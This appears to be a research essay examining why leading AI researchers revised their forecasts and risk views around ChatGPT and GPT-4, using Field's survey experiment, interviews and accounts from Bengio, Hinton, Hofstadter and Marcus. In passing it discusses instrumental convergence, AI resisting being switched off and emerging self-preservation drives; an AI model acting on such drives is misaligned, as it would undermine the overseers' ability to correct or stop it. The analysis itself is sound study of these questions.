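If researchers had been hiding the concern they voiced in 2023, they should already have known the arguments for it and privately accepted them. If they had never considered the arguments, they should have known little about them and changed their minds after hearing them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested both predictions of the second explanation. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers without collecting personal information. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety.

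Field asked how well they knew four ideas from the study of AI safety.

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents to seek things such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
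| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

These ideas are central to the argument that advanced AI could escape human control. People cite instrumental convergence, for example, as the reason to expect a machine to resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to. Someone privately persuaded by the argument for years would probably know the term. So most of these respondents, who answered well after ChatGPT's release, seem unlikely to have been hiding a long-held belief.

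But people can accept an argument without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Field also asked about established machine learning terms, and more than 40% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, as was also the case for Markov random fields. Some respondents' ignorance about AI safety may therefore be unfamiliarity with jargon from outside their specialty.

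Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that scepticism about AI's dangers may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and were worried, but they may have learned the terms because they were worried.

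The second part of Field's survey is a better test because it was an experiment. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about alignment, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

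Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article had similar effects. If researchers dismissed the danger only because nobody had explained it to them, Russell's summary should have raised their concern more than a news story did.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a fairly large effect. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and few people revise their view of the future that quickly. The respondents had also already had plenty of time to read about AI's dangers in the press, so those the arguments could easily persuade had probably changed their minds before the experiment.

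Interviews from before ChatGPT suggest that many researchers had considered the arguments that AI is dangerous, at least when someone raised them, and disagreed. Vael Gates spoke to around 100 AI researchers in March 2022, presented the standard arguments and asked for their views. Field based the survey's statements on the most common objections in 42 of these conversations. The objections included the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, and that people can always turn it off. Researchers who were secretly worried would have had little reason to invent such objections when talking to someone who took the danger seriously.

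The objection that AGI was too far away also depends on a forecast. A researcher who relied on it had to reconsider once she expected HLMI sooner, even if she had hidden nothing and learned no new argument about danger. Bengio's account fits this pattern best. He told Obsolete that he used to think, like many people in machine learning, that the danger was so far away that nothing could be done about it yet. He had said similar things in public. Around 2016, the LessWrong user V_V posted extracts from an interview in which Bengio complained that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". Because his earlier statements match what he now says he believed, preference falsification is an unlikely explanation in his case.

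Bengio doesn't claim to have weighed the arguments fairly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls feeling good about his work while "somehow looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe. In an open letter to staff at AI companies, Bengio (2026) calls this motivated reasoning and says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He also told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

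People who reason in this way don't hide an opinion, because they never let themselves form one. They would give the same comfortable answer in an anonymous survey and mean it. To outsiders, their later warnings would look just like those of people who had kept their concerns secret. Bengio's account relies on his memory, and admitting to a blind spot may be easier than admitting to having stayed silent. But he has given much the same account since 2023, and his earlier public remarks support it.

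Some researchers now seem to be worried in private but quiet in public, though a taboo doesn't seem to be the reason. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke about the dangers to the UN Security Council in September 2026, so nobody at their companies can think the subject is taboo. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, describing an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among the colleagues who stayed. Coxon said they see a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control, but have accepted the race and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

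## What researchers say changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter all said in 2023 that recent language models had made them expect machines to match people far sooner than they had thought. All three could have tried a large model before ChatGPT, so their cases are a good test of why the change came when it did. But people are often wrong about what changed their minds, so it helps to check their explanations against the dates.

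### Bengio's search for failures

Bengio writes that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. He found unusual questions that produced incoherent answers, and took these as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. He had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks these abilities, and had argued in his papers that such systems lacked a necessary ingredient.

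Within a month or two, Bengio was increasingly impressed. He came to think the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and that ChatGPT could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 then made clear progress at reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training and more or better data.

Bengio's judgement about scale matters a lot to his argument. If OpenAI had added a new component for reasoning to GPT-4, he could have concluded that the company had found one missing ingredient and that others might still be needed. If more computing power and data were enough, perhaps nothing was missing. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design, so his judgement was an informed guess.

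Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. This is a much bigger change than the average in the AI Impacts surveys, where the expected wait fell by about a third. One reason is that he had been working for over two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning, while most of his colleagues had no such method in mind. A researcher who thinks he may know how to remove one obstacle will shorten his forecast a great deal when another seems to disappear.

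Bengio's account fits two of the proposed causes well. He believed that language models lacked an ingredient for reasoning, and he changed his mind after using one himself. He doesn't explain why this didn't happen earlier, and he doesn't mention GPT-3 or PaLM. Google had published PaLM's results on word problems nearly eight months before ChatGPT, and developers could already use models that scored about as well as ChatGPT on tests. It seems likely that free access and the attention around ChatGPT led him to try a model thoroughly, and that what he saw changed his forecast.

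Time magazine describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", which sounds more sudden than the month or two in his own account, but it also reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In a WNYC Studios interview about the March 2023 open letter, he mentioned the "unexpected and rapid rise" in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In each version, the change in his views took several months and more than one model.

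Bengio's views on the danger of AI changed in a different way. In 2019 he read and evaluated a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument but still believed the danger was distant. Four years later he found much the same argument alarming because he expected the danger sooner.

He had also learned that people could easily turn a harmless system into a harmful one through prompting and further training. AutoGPT, a program built on OpenAI's models, showed how easily they could make a chatbot pursue goals on the internet. He says he started reading more about AI safety as his concern grew and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. So the safety arguments seem to have mattered to him mostly after he changed his forecast.

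### Hinton's several explanations

Hinton stressed different reasons in several interviews in early May 2023. On 1 May, the day news broke that he had left Google, he was asked what had changed. He said that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which "shocked" him and led him to think it might be a much better form of intelligence (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). The next day he told the BBC that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person, could already do simple reasoning and would probably improve quickly (Fortune, 2023).

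Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Hamilton (2023) reports his reasoning in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*. Hinton said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton later emphasised, at a technology conference on 3 May, that many copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns.

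These reasons are compatible, but they would not all have persuaded Hinton at the same time. Google, where he worked, announced PaLM in April 2022, with its ability to explain jokes among the examples. He dates his alarm to early 2023. Fortune (2024), citing WIRED, reports that he asked a chatbot to explain a joke he had made up, which would have been better evidence than an example Google chose. But if the chatbot's explanation had been enough, we would expect him to have changed his mind in 2022, unless he tried the joke much later than the announcement.

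Hinton's research in late 2022 suggests an explanation that fits the timing better. He was working on ways to train neural networks that might run on low-power analog hardware. A digital computer stores the strength of every connection as an exact number, so any other digital computer can run a perfect copy of the network. An analog device would calculate using the electrical properties of its own components. This could save a lot of energy (Hinton points out that the brain runs on about 30 watts), but the connection strengths the device learned would work properly only on that device. It could pass on its knowledge only by teaching, as people do.

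Digital copies can learn together much more directly. Suppose n copies of a network start with the same connection strengths, w, and each reads different text. Copy i works out a change to those strengths, Δwᵢ, and all the copies then adopt

w_new = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

so each copy benefits from text that only the others have read. Bengio puts spoken language at 39 bits per second. Sending a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each at that rate would take about 13,000 years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a student can learn physics without a copy of the teacher's brain, but even a much smaller gap would be a big advantage.

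In the transcript of *The Godfather of AI* published by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton says he became "really nervous in the beginning of 2023" because of the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than the analog kind. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* treats this idea and PaLM's joke as separate moments of realisation. An interview described in the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* also covers the advantage of digital systems, with ChatGPT and PaLM as examples.

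Engineers had long been able to copy a network from one computer to another, but this advantage was alarming only if the networks were learning something close to human intelligence. PaLM and GPT-4 could have persuaded Hinton that they were, and his work on analog hardware could then have made him see how much faster they might improve. On this reading, neither the new evidence nor what he had known for decades would have been enough alone. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better.

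Hinton's argument about the number of connections is weaker. His estimate of how many times more GPT-4 knows than a person rose from hundreds to a thousand within days, so these figures were illustrations rather than measurements. A model may also know more because it has read more. Hinton made a similar point in 2026, when he said that large models have thousands of times more experience than a person but only about 1% as many connections, so they and the brain are solving different problems.

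Hinton left Google partly to speak freely, but also because of his age and because he wanted his praise of the company to be more credible. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that in March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS News it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He told Lazarus that he had previously more or less ignored that threat. His job may have affected how strongly he spoke, but he says his beliefs had recently changed.

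### Hofstadter before and after ChatGPT

Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a well-known book about how minds might arise from simple parts. His case is the best test of whether access to a model was enough to change researchers' minds, because he published his opinion of GPT-3 after using it and then revised it within about a year.

In June 2022, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* described questions that Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date in October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought most users missed this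 because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text.

He was therefore able to test a model with his own questions, as many researchers first could in December 2022, and it made him more sceptical. This may be partly because GPT-3 seldom flagged nonsense unless the prompt gave it that option. Users who later asked ChatGPT his questions reported that it handled them without a special prompt.

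By mid-2023 Hofstadter was expressing very different views about AI. In *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim interviewed him about his life's work and AI. He said he had once thought machines would take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and described the trauma of having core beliefs "start collapsing". He now thought AI might soon eclipse people, though he couldn't say whether that meant five years, twenty years or something else. He said he thought about it practically every day.

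He attributed this to a long run of surprises, among them a computer's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programs that beat top players at Go, better machine translation, and finally systems that could answer difficult questions and write poetry. Gradually accumulating evidence doesn't seem to fully explain the change, because nearly everything on this list was familiar to him in 2022. His article that year opened with a list of impressive achievements that included Go, translation and GPT-3's fluent prose, yet he concluded that there were no concepts behind GPT-3's words. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new, and he told Kim that with these systems there seemed to be "something more" that deserved the word "I".

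His reasoning also has something in common with Bengio's belief in a missing ingredient. Hofstadter had argued that a self depends on a "strange loop", in which a system represents and refers to itself. He told Kim he was completely surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. GPT-3 worked that way too, so he could have been surprised in 2020 if he had thought it was doing any deep thinking. (The one-way description applies only to the steps that produce each word, because a language model also reuses its own output.)

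He kept some of his doubts. He mentioned a recent "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. The Decoder (2023) quoted him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know only text as reliable authorities on the world. But he now thought that symbols have meaning when they track the world consistently over a long time, and that these systems were doing this to a great extent. He says he had held roughly this view of meaning since the 1970s. If so, he kept the same standard and changed his mind about whether the machines met it.

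### Why some language researchers were surprised in 2022

NLP researchers had paid close attention to GPT-3. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale University, told Quanta Magazine that everyone had read the paper and was gossiping about it. So researchers who changed their minds only after ChatGPT had usually already heard about GPT-3.

Some researchers held back partly because the argument about large models had become a contest between two camps. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalls that the whole community organised itself for and against the "stochastic parrots" paper, and she found the dispute so stressful that she left Twitter. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw people she admired on opposite sides and didn't know which to join. Liam Dugan said that a doctoral student who wanted to do lasting work more or less had to take a side, because that choice dictated how you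 looked at problems.

A researcher in that position has a reason to discount evidence that favours the other camp. If Dugan had accepted that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, he would have been agreeing with people he considered crazy. This helps explain why showing GPT-3 to others had not changed his own view of scaling. It can't explain much of the AI Impacts result, though, because many authors at machine learning conferences work on other subjects and weren't involved in the dispute.

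Other interviewees emphasise the practical effects. McCoy said a rival's result often makes one research project pointless, but ChatGPT did this to entire types of research. Iz Beltagy said it showed a huge gap between OpenAI and everybody else. Tal Linzen of New York University said that five or ten years earlier he would never have expected a language model to do what you asked when you typed in an instruction. His remark fits the explanation that instruction tuning made a model's abilities much easier to see.

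The interviewees don't agree on a single turning point. Julian Michael called the release of BERT in 2018 a phase transition for the field and GPT-3 something "more visceral". Chris Callison-Burch had his crisis in 2020. Most of them were describing what happened to their research and careers, and a linguist could find her topic obsolete without forming any opinion about when machines would do every job. The interviews are therefore better evidence of when researchers felt the effects of language models than of when they changed their forecasts.

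### Those who did not move

In the summer of 2022, Hofstadter, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and the psychologist Steven Pinker exchanged emails about GPT-3 with the bloggers Scott Alexander and Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, and the other four by its blunders. A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind, but Marcus had not.

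Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, reprints seven predictions that he published on Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out. He expected GPT-4 to make foolish errors that nobody could fully predict, to invent facts fluently and to remain unreliable at reasoning. He also predicted that larger models would help only up to a point, and that general AI would need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. He believes GPT-4 and every model since have confirmed these predictions.

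Predictions are better evidence than memories, but most of these could not show who was right about scaling, because someone who expected larger models to keep bringing broad gains would also have expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. The two sides disagreed about how much better GPT-4 would be, and on many tests it was a lot better. Marcus was writing in late 2025, and developers have since released considerably more capable models. He believes that general AI is possible, but doubts that language models will get there on their own.

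He says others were more impressed because company leaders exaggerated, journalists repeated the exaggerations with too little scepticism, and the models were better at seeming right than at being right. Emily Bender gives a related explanation, quoted on the language blog Language Hat, that we have built machines that generate text mindlessly but haven't learned "how to stop imagining the mind behind it".

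Both explanations could account for some of the change, and a chatbot that seems to converse is more likely than GPT-3's raw continuations to give the impression of a mind. But neither explanation fits Bengio well. If fluent writing had fooled him, he would probably have been impressed at first and noticed the flaws later. He noticed the flaws first, and at that point his opinion of ChatGPT was close to Marcus's.

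Marcus and Bengio may also have been asking different questions. Marcus wanted to know whether people could rely on the system, and one absurd answer counts heavily against its reliability. Bengio was asking how soon such systems might reach human level, so the improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 mattered more to him than the remaining errors. Yann LeCun, who saw nothing revolutionary in ChatGPT, was mainly judging its techniques.

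### How far to trust the accounts

Psychologists have good reason to doubt what people say about the causes of their own judgements. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a judgement, they often give a plausible cause rather than one they have observed.

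Evidence is the most plausible reason for a scientist to change her mind, so researchers are likely to mention an experiment, such as trying a joke or a difficult question on a model, and to leave out worried friends or a month of newspaper headlines. Their accounts probably overstate the influence of what the models showed and understate the influence of media attention and other people's opinions.

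There are signs of such influence in the researchers' accounts. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but when he explained his new views in writing, he credited a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 for the argument about digital computers. Hofstadter brought up an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. The researchers may have reached their conclusions separately and then borrowed each other's reasons, which would make the reasons look more widely and independently held than they were.

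We can trust researchers' accounts more on what failed to change their minds, especially if there is a record from the time. Hofstadter's 2022 article shows that using GPT-3 did not persuade him. Bengio says he read Russell's book without acting on it, and he has no obvious motive to invent a story that doesn't flatter him. Hinton's account is harder to check because there seems to be no public record of what he thought of PaLM in 2022.

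The best-known accounts are also a skewed selection. News organisations sought out Hinton and Bengio partly because a famous scientist who turns against his own life's work makes a good story. A researcher who moved her forecast from 2060 to 2047 and kept working as before is closer to the average in the surveys, but she is unlikely to be profiled. Among the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio and Hinton changed their minds and LeCun did not. These three are a fairer sample, though a tiny one, because the award committee chose them for their earlier work.

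The table compares the researchers' accounts, including that of Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft. The last column gives the cause that fits best, which sometimes differs from the one the researcher emphasises.

| Person | Access before changing their mind | Stated trigger | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Could have used GPT-3 from late 2021, but doesn't mention doing so | Using ChatGPT for a month or two, then GPT-4's better reasoning | First-hand use, and a belief that an ingredient was missing |
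| Hinton | PaLM, inside Google | PaLM explaining a joke, GPT-4's knowledge, and how easily digital copies share what they learn | Several models adding up, and an old fact that now mattered more |
| Hofstadter | GPT-3, by June 2022 | A long run of achievements, ending with ChatGPT and GPT-4 | More capable models that were easier to use |
| Callison-Burch | GPT-3, in 2020 | Trying it on his students' research problems | Early access |
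| Dugan | GPT-3, before ChatGPT | The release of ChatGPT | Distrust of the camp that believed in scaling |
| Bubeck | An early version of GPT-4, months before its release | GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in code | GPT-4's new abilities, and a belief that an ingredient was missing |
| Marcus | No direct access to GPT-3 in 2020 | None, because he considers the models still unreliable | Did not change his mind |
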